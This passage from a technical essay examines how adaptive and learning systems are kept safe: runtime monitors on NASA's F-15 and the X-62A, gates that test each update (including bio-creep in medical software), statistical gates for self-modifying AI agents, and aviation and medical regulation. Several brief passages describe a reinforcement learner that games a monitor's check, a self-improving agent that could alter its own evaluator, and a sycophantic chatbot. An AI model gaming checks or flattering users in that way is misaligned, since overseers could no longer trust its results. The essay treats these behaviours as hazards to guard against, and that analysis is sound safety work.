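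One project therefore combined the outputs of several monitors into a single score. It used fuzzy rules and Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence from different sources that can represent ignorance. The researchers tried this on data from an F-15 simulator and planned a traffic-light-style warning for the pilot. Their evidence was heuristic, and a high score does not guarantee safety.

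These monitors can give warning before the aircraft is in danger, which a limit on acceleration or altitude cannot. But learning can also settle smoothly on the wrong answer, as it would in the water heater with the faulty thermometer, so confidence measures seem better suited to slowing or stopping the learning than to serving as the last defence.

A monitor can also use such estimates to choose between networks. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) studied a simulated drone that taxis along a runway using a camera. One of its two trained networks had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centre line, and the other made large errors when the aircraft was far to the opposite side. If the active network performs badly, the monitor switches to the other one if that meets the requirements, and otherwise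 to a conventional fallback. Both networks were frozen, so the study did not test a network that changes after engineers have identified its weaknesses.

### NASA's learning F-15

In 2006 NASA began flying a heavily modified F-15 with a neural network that learned during flight. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* describes how the network adjusted its weights to reduce the difference between the aircraft's response and that of a reference model. The network ran on a single research processor, and its commands passed through safety limits in a flight computer with four redundant channels. The flight computer also held the conventional control laws.

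The engineers worried most about a hardover, in which the network suddenly drives a control surface to one extreme and holds it there. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe two monitors for this in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The simpler one compared measurements such as acceleration with fixed limits. In a simulated pitch hardover, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but it didn't allow for the aircraft's momentum, and the aircraft reached about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never triggered.

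Its replacement, the floating limiter, placed a window around the network's commands that could move only slowly. The network could command rapid changes within the window, but if its commands kept moving in one direction, they reached the edge. The limiter then capped the command, signalled the network to stop learning, and started a timer. If the network kept commanding past the edge for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws. With the limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with a fault in the small wings near the nose, the peak was 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it.

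To test the limiter, the team ran a simulated manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. In a few cases with the largest failures, the limiter was too sensitive and disconnected the network almost as soon as it engaged.

The flights gave mixed results. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report tests in which the computer froze the left stabilator, a tail surface that controls both pitch and roll. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Learning generally improved the pitch response. But one pilot experienced a roll oscillation, in which his corrections and the aircraft's response got out of step, and he rated roll control 7 in two of three tests.

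Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation partly to the network's dead zones, a safety feature that protected it against drift. One of the network's weights could have corrected the roll response, but throughout the task the errors that would have adjusted this weight were too small to leave the dead zone. The floating limiter was not designed for this problem, since an oscillating command never pushes in one direction for long.

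In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found that one of the network's inputs was closely correlated with the error that drove its learning, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. Signals also took 50 to 63 milliseconds to pass between the network and the flight computer. The growing gain and this delay together produced oscillation similar to that in the made-up aircraft. The team removed the input, made the weights decay, and slowed the learning during large commands and whenever a measure of the network's confidence was low.

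With the stabilator frozen in its neutral position, the average ratings for precise formation flying were:

| Controller | Average rating (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No learning | 4 |
| Original network | 5 |
| Redesigned network | 3 |

The largest roll-rate error in a banking manoeuvre was about 14 degrees a second without learning and 7 with the redesigned network. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

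According to Bosworth's summary of the earlier flights, turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The flights therefore show that a network can learn usefully in flight within fixed limits. The evidence that those limits would contain a serious network failure comes from simulation.

### The X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test control software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reports that developers loaded AI agents into it in early December 2022 and made several flights over several days (DARPA, 2023). Within a year, agents were flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base describes nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed, it takes just over a second to cover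 2,000 feet. DefenseScoop reports that the X-62A made 27 autonomous interceptions in eight flights during a later experiment.

Over 21 of the flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software but left the core safety system the same. The Air Current describes that system as a set of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitor over 200 limits, and adds that the conditions for AI control were tightly constrained. Sha and colleagues had a similar use in mind, in which a stable outer layer lets engineers change the inner one quickly.

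The X-62A's agents probably learned between flights. The accounts from DARPA and Edwards describe people installing and changing software, and neither describes an agent updating itself in the air. Some doubt remains because *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* mentions developing and testing capabilities "in real-time using machine learning". If the agents did not change during flights, the X-62A is good evidence for run-time assurance around a complex, frequently updated system, but the F-15 is better evidence about a system that adapts during use.

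### When the unverified controller keeps learning

The more recent paper *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* argues that any switching rule is limited by how well engineers know the fallback controller's recoverable region. It proposes identifying such regions at design time, then constructing the one to use during operation based on the context. The car, for example, would use different thresholds on wet and dry roads.

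Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use run-time checks instead of verifying the fallback controller in advance. They prove that the architecture is safe, and in a simulated group of F-16s it prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the unverified controller is adaptive, and the monitor returns control to it once the system is safe and stable again.

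Unlike a fixed controller, one that keeps learning may come to rely on the monitor. If a car's evaluator rewards short journeys, the learner may learn to approach every obstacle at full speed and leave the braking to the fallback controller. Each stop is safe under the stated assumptions, but the car uses the fallback controller far more often. If the fallback controller fails once in 10,000 uses, the expected wait for a failure is more than 800 years at one use a month, but less than three years at ten uses a day. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

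*Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018) proposes a monitor that blocks a reinforcement learner's unsafe actions and penalises the learner for them, so that it proposes fewer. The paper gives no experimental results. The penalty is fairly harmless if, for example, the monitor enforces a minimum distance and measures it with its own sensor, because the learner can then avoid the penalty only by keeping that distance. If the monitor relies on anything the learner produces, the learner may learn to avoid the penalty by producing whatever passes the monitor's check.

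### Missed alarms, false alarms and handovers

A monitor can miss a danger or intervene when there is none, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a fleet faces one real collision threat every 100,000 flight hours and its monitor intervenes needlessly once every 1,000. Pilots would experience 100 needless interventions for each useful one. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

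The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. In tests in 1995, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from these tests that pilots would not consider an intervention a nuisance if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Lift designers face the opposite trade-off, because a door that reopens needlessly delays the lift by a few seconds, while one that fails to detect a person can crush them.

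The handover can itself be dangerous. The F-15 pilot required that the aircraft's acceleration change by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways when the network was disconnected. The design by He and Schumann switches gradually to avoid such jolts. Gradual switching takes time, however, and a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m every tenth of a second.

Monitors also depend on their sensors. If the car's distance sensor reads 5 m too far, the fallback controller takes over at 38.2 m and the car hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. If the reading is correct but arrives half a second late, the car is 10 m closer to the obstacle by then and hits it at about 8 m/s. *Physical AI* warns that slow perception can invalidate a safety guarantee. It also describes how voltage problems can corrupt data in otherwise isolated components, so a monitor that shares a power supply with the learner may fail at the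 same time as the learner.

If the navigation system is faulty, Auto GCAS might roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the subsystems it depends on and does not intervene if one has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

### No safe fallback, or no simple condition

A fallback controller for a car can usually stop the car. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling for a fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. In some systems, though, a monitor can detect danger but has no safe state to switch to. A pump that is keeping up a patient's blood pressure cannot simply stop, and according to the FAA study, a badly damaged aircraft may have no working settings to revert to.

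Monitors cannot detect other hazards, because nobody can write them as a condition on measurable quantities. This is a common difficulty with AI agents built on language models. But engineers can require a person's approval for any payment above £500, and a program can check this before the money leaves. The rule would also need to cover totals, since otherwise ten payments of £450 would all pass. Gopinath (2026) observes in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that a response may be harmless as advice but consequential when it directly starts a payment or alters a database. A monitor at the point of action can therefore be useful even if it cannot interpret the agent's reasoning.

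But many harmful decisions don't break such rules. For example, the medical agent that reassured someone with a gunshot wound didn't make a payment or delete a file. To catch that error, a monitor would have to assess both the message and the patient's condition. A second language model used for this might make the same mistakes as the first.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a way to make more hazards checkable. In their design for vehicles and robots, large AI models turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects, positions and rules. Conventional software can check this description, and a Simplex layer with a verified controller takes over when the software finds a violation. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the whole design. They acknowledge that sensor noise and uncertainty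 carry over into the description, and that in open surroundings the match between observations and concepts is often incomplete. The monitor would not detect a hazard left out of the description, as the tow cable was left out of the autonomous ship's model.

Stopping is not always safe for an agent either. An agent drafting an email can wait for a person, but one that stops halfway through moving a hospital's prescriptions to a new database may leave some patients without a current record. Gopinath also points out that a system can satisfy a limit on what it may do by refusing every useful task, and therefore adds a set of behaviours that the system must remain able to perform. Engineers could require the hospital's agent to finish or undo each patient's transfer before it stops. They can check that condition without judging whether the prescriptions are right.

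## Testing each update before it is used

A monitor checks each action against a condition, but some harmful changes never cause an action to violate one. An updated hospital model might miss slightly more deteriorating patients than the old version without giving any single score that looks wrong. Testers can find the fault by running both versions on the records of a few thousand patients with known outcomes and counting the misses. An update gate makes such a test compulsory. The system may propose changes, but each change takes effect only after it passes a test on data that was not used to produce it.

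A gate tests each change before the system uses it, unlike a monitor, which checks the system's actions during use. Because a gate tests one change at a time, with some probability of error, it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof that covers every change adaptation could reach. However, a gate needs no mathematical model of the system, so engineers can use it for a neural network that is too large to analyse. It also turns online learning into a series of frozen systems, because each approved version stays fixed until another one passes.

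Suppose the hospital's model flags 90 of every 100 patients who will deteriorate, a sensitivity of 90 per cent. The hospital accepts an update that loses up to 5 points of sensitivity, provided it improves something else. Testers freeze the candidate, collect new records and run both versions on the same patients. They approve the candidate only if the data rule out a loss of more than 5 points, with a 5 per cent chance of error. If the two versions disagree about 10 per cent of deteriorating patients, the testers need about 250 such patients to give an equally good candidate an 80 per cent chance of passing. If 2 per cent of all patients deteriorate, they need records of about 12,500 patients.

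### How a series of passes can end in harm

The hospital's rule compares each candidate with the current version. Three successive updates can therefore pass even though sensitivity falls from 90 per cent to 85, 80 and then 75, while specificity rises by 0.1 percentage points each time. Compared with the original, the final version misses 15 more of every 100 deteriorating patients and raises three fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients who stay well.

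Cautious statistical testing slows this decline but does not stop it. With 250 deteriorating patients, a candidate update that is 5 percentage points less sensitive passes the sensitivity test only 5 per cent of the time. One that is 2.5 points less sensitive passes about a third of the time, and a developer can keep submitting candidates.

A sound approval rule can also make errors by chance, and the risk grows with the number of tests. If twenty worthless updates are tested independently at the 5 per cent level, the chance of wrongly approving at least one is 64 per cent.

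### Bio-creep in simulated medical updates

The term "bio-creep" for this gradual decline comes from drug research, where it can occur if each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software while the FDA was considering letting manufacturers install updates under a plan agreed in advance. They thought the risk was greater for software than for drugs because software can be changed so quickly.

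The study compared six approval policies. Fixed keeps the first version permanently, and Blind approves every candidate. Baseline tests each candidate against the first version and Reset tests it against the current one, both at the 5 per cent level. BAC and BABR test each candidate against every version approved so far and limit the errors that build up over many tests.

In the hospital example, Reset permits the full decline to 75 per cent. Baseline stops it at 85, because 80 is 10 points below the original. But Baseline can allow a large drop after a real improvement. If updates had raised sensitivity from 70 to 85 per cent, Baseline would let a later update reduce it almost to 65.

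BAC stands for "bad approval count", the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable next to any version approved earlier, so the definition covers slow decline as well as bad luck. BABR stands for "bad approval and benchmark ratios". A benchmark is an approved version that has also proved superior to the previous benchmark, and the bad approval ratio is

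bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

A similar ratio limits false benchmarks. Feng and colleagues divide by the number of benchmarks rather than the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the approval count by alternating between two nearly equal versions.

Both policies work from an error budget, which was 0.2 in the simulations. Each candidate's tests use part of it, so the budget could cover 20 candidates with a 1 per cent chance of wrongful approval each. Under BAC, each share returns to the budget when the test passes out of the window, which was 15 periods long. With an endless window, the shares never return, and the budget eventually becomes so small that the gate can approve almost nothing. BABR also adds to the budget when it finds a benchmark. One new benchmark in the window doubles the budget to 0.4.

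The gate compares a candidate with every earlier version, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can get through only by passing the first comparison it should fail, so one error allowance covers the whole series, however many comparisons it contains.

Feng and colleagues simulated each scenario 50 times, allowing a loss of 5 points in both sensitivity and specificity. In the steady-decline scenario, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the worse measure switching each time. In the mixed scenario, proposed updates improved for 15 periods, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the third scenario, the developer retrained the same model on a growing set of records. The table shows sensitivity in per cent.

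| Policy | Steady decline, at the end | Mixed proposals, at the end | Growing data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Blind | Uninformative | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

Reset lost 7 points in the steady decline, while BAC and BABR lost about 1. Baseline also did well in the decline but did badly with mixed proposals, where it approved about 42 updates and its performance rose and fell with the developer's. BAC and BABR came close to the best gated result in both scenarios. In the third scenario, nearly every update was good, and all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95 per cent. Blind did best, while the more cautious policies, including BAC and BABR, took longer to reach that level. The best policy therefore depends on how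 good the proposals are, which nobody knows beforehand.

These guarantees assume that the patients stay the same. In another simulation, conditions changed in cycles, so a version that was worse on average looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of these versions, and its average sensitivity was 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for never updating. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also accept that neither policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with the automatic gate working between reviews.

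### When the patients change

Feng later designed a gate for changing populations. It has an extra option, which is to let the model abstain and leave the judgement to a doctor, at a fixed cost δ. The gate runs several approval strategies side by side, from always abstaining to approving everything, and gives each a weight. After every period, it multiplies a strategy's weight by

e^(−λL)

where L is the strategy's average loss in that period, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how fast the gate learns. At λ = 1.6, roughly the value in the simulations, a strategy whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's loses about 15 per cent of its weight relative to the other. Feng proves that the expected average loss stays below δ + ε, where ε is a margin that the designer picks.

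The proof assumes that conditions change by no more than a known amount from one period to the next, and that each period provides a new random sample of patients with correct outcomes. It excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. A similar problem arises when a model's alerts change treatment and therefore the recorded outcomes. The bound also applies to the average loss, so the loss can be very high in one month if it is low in others. The bound can be loose too. In the simulations, ε was 60 per cent of δ, which allowed an average loss 1.6 times that of abstaining.

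In four simulated settings, some stable and some shifting, the 12-strategy version of the gate did at least as well as the best single strategy. On intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019, a frozen model's loss in predicting deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The gate kept average loss at about 0.08. Approving every quarterly retraining without testing gave a lower average, 0.075, because that developer's updates happened to be good.

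Abstaining suits a model that advises doctors, but a flight controller can abstain only if a fallback controller can fly the aircraft.

### Algorithms that may return nothing

The test can also be built into the learning algorithm. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) does this for reinforcement learning, where an update changes the system's rule for choosing actions. The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable chance of error. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to search for a better rule, then tests only the best candidate, once, on the rest. If the test cannot show that the candidate meets the minimum, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

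The method tests only one candidate because testing two on the same data would give two chances to pass by luck, which could double the error rate. The test can use old records because it reweights them. Suppose the old rule gave a large dose on 20 per cent of occasions and the new one would give it on 40 per cent. Each recorded result of a large dose then counts double. Over a sequence of decisions the weights multiply, so a record consisting of ten large doses would count 1,024 times. A few records can therefore dominate the estimate, which is one reason the method needs so much data.

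Repetition weakens this guarantee too. The paper originally stated that after k rounds of improvement, the chance of having accepted at least one bad rule is at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5 per cent, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds and no longer limits the risk.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea from poor performance to any harm that the user can measure. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

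Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is what the algorithm produces from it, and g measures the undesirable behaviour, with positive values meaning too much of it. A better score cannot make up for violating a constraint of this form. Designers often discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the score instead, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

The main safety example for the Seldonian algorithm was insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. The algorithm used a detailed simulator of human metabolism to adjust the rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal. A new rule must not make low blood sugar more common, since that can cause coma and death. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar often proposed rules that increased it. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a rule in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five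 months of simulated data.

If 200 trials produce no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The algorithm was also "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that it relied on convenient statistical assumptions that are only approximately true. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues present it as a proof of principle that nobody should use on patients as it stands, and they say the framework does not prevent harms the user never considered. When an algorithm returns nothing, the existing rule stays in place, which helps only if that rule is still safe.

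### Gates for AI agents that rewrite themselves

Many self-improving AI agents keep any change that raises their score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and believing every positive result. PACE instead runs the old and new agents on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It keeps an evidence score that starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.5 whenever only the new agent succeeds, and is halved whenever only the old one does. PACE adopts the change if the evidence score reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run with some losses. If a change brings no improvement, the chance of its score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the score is checked.

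In tests with small language models, ZayxShawn hid one real improvement among noisy proposals. The keep-if-better rule adopted about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42 per cent brought no improvement. PACE adopted only the real improvement in each of five runs, but so did an ordinary paired test of fixed size. When none of the proposals was a real improvement, the keep-if-better rule still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest agent's score fell by 4.9 points. PACE's guarantee covers each decision separately, so it could still adopt about five out of 100 worthless proposals.

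Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the error over an entire run. They replace the Gödel machine's proof of benefit with a statistical test, and one of their schemes gives test number k an error allowance of

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

These allowances add up to no more than δ, no matter how many tests are run. If δ is 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. The chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement therefore stays below 5 per cent. The agent must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much budget it has used.

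Because each successive test is stricter, good changes become less likely to pass. In one synthetic setting, a small real improvement passed 28.7 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, but only 4.6 per cent of the time at the tenth test's level. In simulations of tuning a numerical program, a quick screening test alone accepted at least one bad change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. The full method accepted no bad changes, but used about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5 per cent test on each change also accepted none and used slightly fewer comparisons than the full method, so the run-wide budget brought no benefit there. Wu and colleagues also state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses, because a change can improve the average and still make a rare disaster more likely.

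A self-modifying agent may also change the conditions in which it works, so that earlier test results no longer apply. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines a shrinking error budget with a correction for this effect, but does not prove that the combination is safe. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that general guarantees about learning from limited data still hold after self-modification only if the complexity of the models the agent can reach is bounded. A gate that uses fresh data is less exposed to this problem because it tests one frozen candidate at a time.

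All these tests check a single score. Hamm and Zhang (2026), whose method TAME is unrelated to the agent-memory method of the same name, add a check on each category of task. A change must raise the average by a set margin, and no category may fall more than a tolerance η below a reference level. If the reference is the current version, a category can fall by kη over k updates, which is bio-creep again. If it is the starting version, the total fall never exceeds η plus twice the measurement error, however many updates are accepted. Using the category's best level so far as the reference also protects later gains.

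Hamm and Zhang had a language model revise its own instructions for six kinds of mathematical problem. Under two rules for accepting updates that did not check individual categories, the score in at least one category fell by more than 20 points at some point in 13 of 30 runs. In one run the average score rose from 39 to 61 per cent while geometry fell from 29 to 8. Testing only the final version would have missed the losses in all 13 runs, although people would have been using the worse versions in the meantime. No such losses occurred in 30 runs under rules that compared each category with its starting or best level. Comparing with the current version also prevented them in 15 runs, but those runs included only about four updates each. In longer simulations where the categories conflicted strongly, category losses occurred in 20 to 58 per cent of runs under that rule, and in under 1 per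 cent under the rules that used the starting or best level.

Protection again reduced the improvement somewhat. The average rose by 44 points with the keep-if-better rule, 37 when the reference was the starting level and 34 when it was the best level. Those runs used smaller samples than the theorems require. When Hamm and Zhang enforced the theorems' conditions in simulation with 100 test items per category, the gate accepted one change in 18,000 runs.

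*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (July 2026) describes an agent design in which each update must improve performance on held-out data, reach a minimum safety score, add no more than a set amount of risk, use only approved permissions and be reversible. The agent cannot alter the thresholds. The limit on added risk compares each update only with the current version, so risk could build up over many updates. Only the minimum safety score would stop this buildup, and only for hazards that the score measures.

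### Reusing the test data

Fresh test data are expensive, especially when each record needs a doctor's diagnosis. But a developer who reuses a test set learns about it from the results and can begin to fit updates to it, even unintentionally. Hamm and Zhang measured this effect by using the same small test set for 100 decisions about whether to keep an update, keeping it only if it scored better. With 10 problems per category, the set overstated the true gain by 6.8 points when the model could see the problems and by 4.6 when it could not. With 40 per category, it overstated the gain by about 1 point.

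The developer can learn less from a test if told only whether the candidate passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* describes the developer's possible choices as a tree that branches at each result. Over ten tests, a developer who follows a fixed plan and sees only passes and fails could submit at most 1,023 different candidates, counting every branch. Testers could make the standard strict enough for all 1,023, but few good updates would then pass. Because successive versions of a model tend to be very similar, the 2022 paper is able to use a less strict standard.

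### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

After the gate, developers can add a trial in real conditions called shadow running, in which the new version receives live data but nobody acts on its outputs. A hospital can then compare the new version's scores with what happens to patients without putting them at risk. However, the outcomes still reflect treatment prompted by the old version. Shadow running is also a weak test of a controller, because the new version's commands don't affect the system it is meant to control. If the made-up aircraft flies with a gain of 6 while a version with a gain of 20 runs in shadow, the aircraft stays steady and the shadow version's commands look reasonable, but the aircraft would start to oscillate once those commands reached the tail.

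In a staged release, a small share of users receive the new version first. Suppose an update harms one patient in 1,000 and a hospital group sees 2,000 patients a day. The group needs five confirmed cases to recognise the problem, and each case takes a week to confirm. With a full release, the fifth case occurs after 2.5 days and is confirmed after 9.5, by which time the update has harmed about 19 patients. If only 5 per cent of patients get the new version, the fifth case is confirmed after 57 days, but the update has harmed about 6 patients. Staging reduces the harm done before the problem is recognised, but delays the benefit when the update is good. It requires a fleet or a large group of patients, so it cannot be used for a single spacecraft.

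All these trials can miss rare harms. If an update harms one patient in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 patients has less than a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case. A trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance. Hamm and Zhang point out that no performance test detects another kind of dangerous change, in which an update removes one of several safeguards against the same failure. An infusion pump with two dose checks performs just as well with one, as long as that one works.

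Other harms take too long to appear. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose makers judge it by whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. If its developer released an update every month, about 30 more would be in use before anyone could fully assess the first. A measure such as agreement with a scan would be available sooner, but it would only be a proxy for the diagnosis.

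Rollback restores an earlier version, so the developer must have kept one that still works. After a change in patients or equipment, the old version may be worse than the faulty new one. Rollback may also leave part of the fault in place because, according to Gong and colleagues, an unsafe change can survive the removal of its source if other parts of the system have already built on it. For example, deleting an agent's bad skill does not remove the workflows the agent wrote using that skill, or retrain a model that learned from those workflows. Gong and colleagues recommend recording where each component came from, and checking after a repair that the failure does not return as the system keeps adapting.

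Rollback also cannot undo what a version did while in use, such as the bad advice users had already received from the sycophantic GPT-4o.

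## What regulators allow a system to change

In most safety-critical fields, a regulator decides what may change after approval and who has to agree to it, so the maker cannot judge alone whether its update gate is good enough. Some rules require a new approval or test for every change. Others let the maker describe a set of changes in advance, along with the tests that each must pass, and then make those changes without seeking approval again. A few, most of them still proposals, would let a system keep changing under supervision.

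### Aviation: frozen at approval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and is meant to apply eventually across aviation. It contains general standards for AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them.

The proposal excludes online learning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA explains that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Makers are to train their models offline and introduce each new version through a controlled and documented change. Monitoring continues in service to detect deterioration and new risks, but the system may not correct itself in response.

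These rules are not yet law. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will then adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

In the meantime, makers can look to EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which the agency is using as the basis for the rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, is not binding, but EASA can apply it to individual certification projects. It covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning. It also limits how dangerous a failure of the AI may be. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level, from A for the most critical to E for those with no effect on safety, and the level determines how rigorous the development has to be. The table shows what EASA will accept at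 first. Supervised learning uses examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data that has no such answers.

| Worst effect of a failure | Usual level | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | No | No |
| Hazardous | B | No | No |
| Major | C | Yes | No |
| Minor | D | Yes | Yes |

Engineers can often give a component a lower assurance level if an independent part of the design would contain its failure. EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning constituent, which is the model and the ordinary software and hardware that support it. A maker therefore cannot lower the model's assurance level by adding a monitor within the same constituent.

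In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge), and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. Including reinforcement learning does not necessarily permit learning in flight, because a maker can do all the trial and error in a simulator and then freeze the result. EASA did not mention learning in operation in its announcement. The addition addresses a gap in the existing rules, which, according to a paper on air transport by Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, gave makers no adequate way to show that a model trained by reinforcement learning complied.

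The US position is less formal, because the FAA roadmap is a plan and not a regulation. The roadmap separates learned AI from learning AI. The FAA expects its existing performance-based rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI, although engineers will need new methods of showing compliance. It treats learning AI as a research topic. A learning system would need safety assurance built into the learning process or the operating environment. The FAA might also need new regulations for it, such as requirements for active monitoring or for recurrent certification, in which the system would be reapproved at intervals.

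The FAA wants to gain experience first where mistakes do less harm, such as in experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would be minor. This is sensible, but evidence from these uses does not transfer easily to airliners. A thousand safe hours on a small drone are weak evidence that a function on an airliner will fail no more than once in a billion hours.

Both agencies' categories fit some self-adapting systems poorly. EASA's concept paper applies to systems that contain machine-learning models. An adaptive controller like the X-15's MH-96 has no such model, so the ordinary rules for flight controls and software would presumably apply, even though it changes its own gains in flight. An AI agent with fixed weights and a growing memory does contain a model, but assessors who look only at the model could classify the agent as frozen. The FAA's test of whether an implementation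 is "static in the operating environment" seems better suited to agents, since an agent that keeps adding to its memory is not static.

### Weapons and industrial controls

The US Defense Department's rules for autonomous weapons do not forbid learning. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, a weapon must go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The tests must show that it has kept its safety features and still operates as intended.

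Applied strictly, this rule makes online learning impractical. If a drone updated its target recognition after every flight and each new evaluation took a month, it could fly about 12 times a year. The military could collect data from many flights and test one update a month, but the drone would then be updated periodically instead of learning online. The rule also depends on somebody noticing that the operating state has changed, which is easy when engineers install a new model and harder when the system adjusts a stored value by itself.

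IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic and programmable control systems, mostly advises against a much simpler kind of change called dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its software on the remaining hardware after some hardware fails. The standard grades safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4. The 2010 edition lists dynamic reconfiguration as "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. For a function that works continuously, level 2 means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

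"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A maker who wants to use dynamic reconfiguration has to justify it in the safety plan and get the assessor's agreement. The standard also discourages using AI to correct faults at the same three levels. Neither entry was written with today's learning systems in mind. But if a maker must justify moving a known program to another processor, it will be harder to justify a program whose behaviour nobody has seen before.

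### Medicine: changes within an approved plan

US medical regulation gives makers more freedom to change their devices. In a predetermined change control plan, a maker lists the changes it intends to make to a device after approval and explains how it will test them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can introduce each change in the plan without another marketing submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise these plans in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on plans for devices that use AI. It contains recommendations, so makers may propose other ways to satisfy the law.

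A plan has three parts. The hospital model that flags 90 per cent of deteriorating patients can illustrate them:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists specific changes that it can test. For example, it might plan to retrain the model on new records from the same kinds of hospital in order to reduce false alarms. "Improve the model" would be too vague, because nobody could determine which changes it covered.
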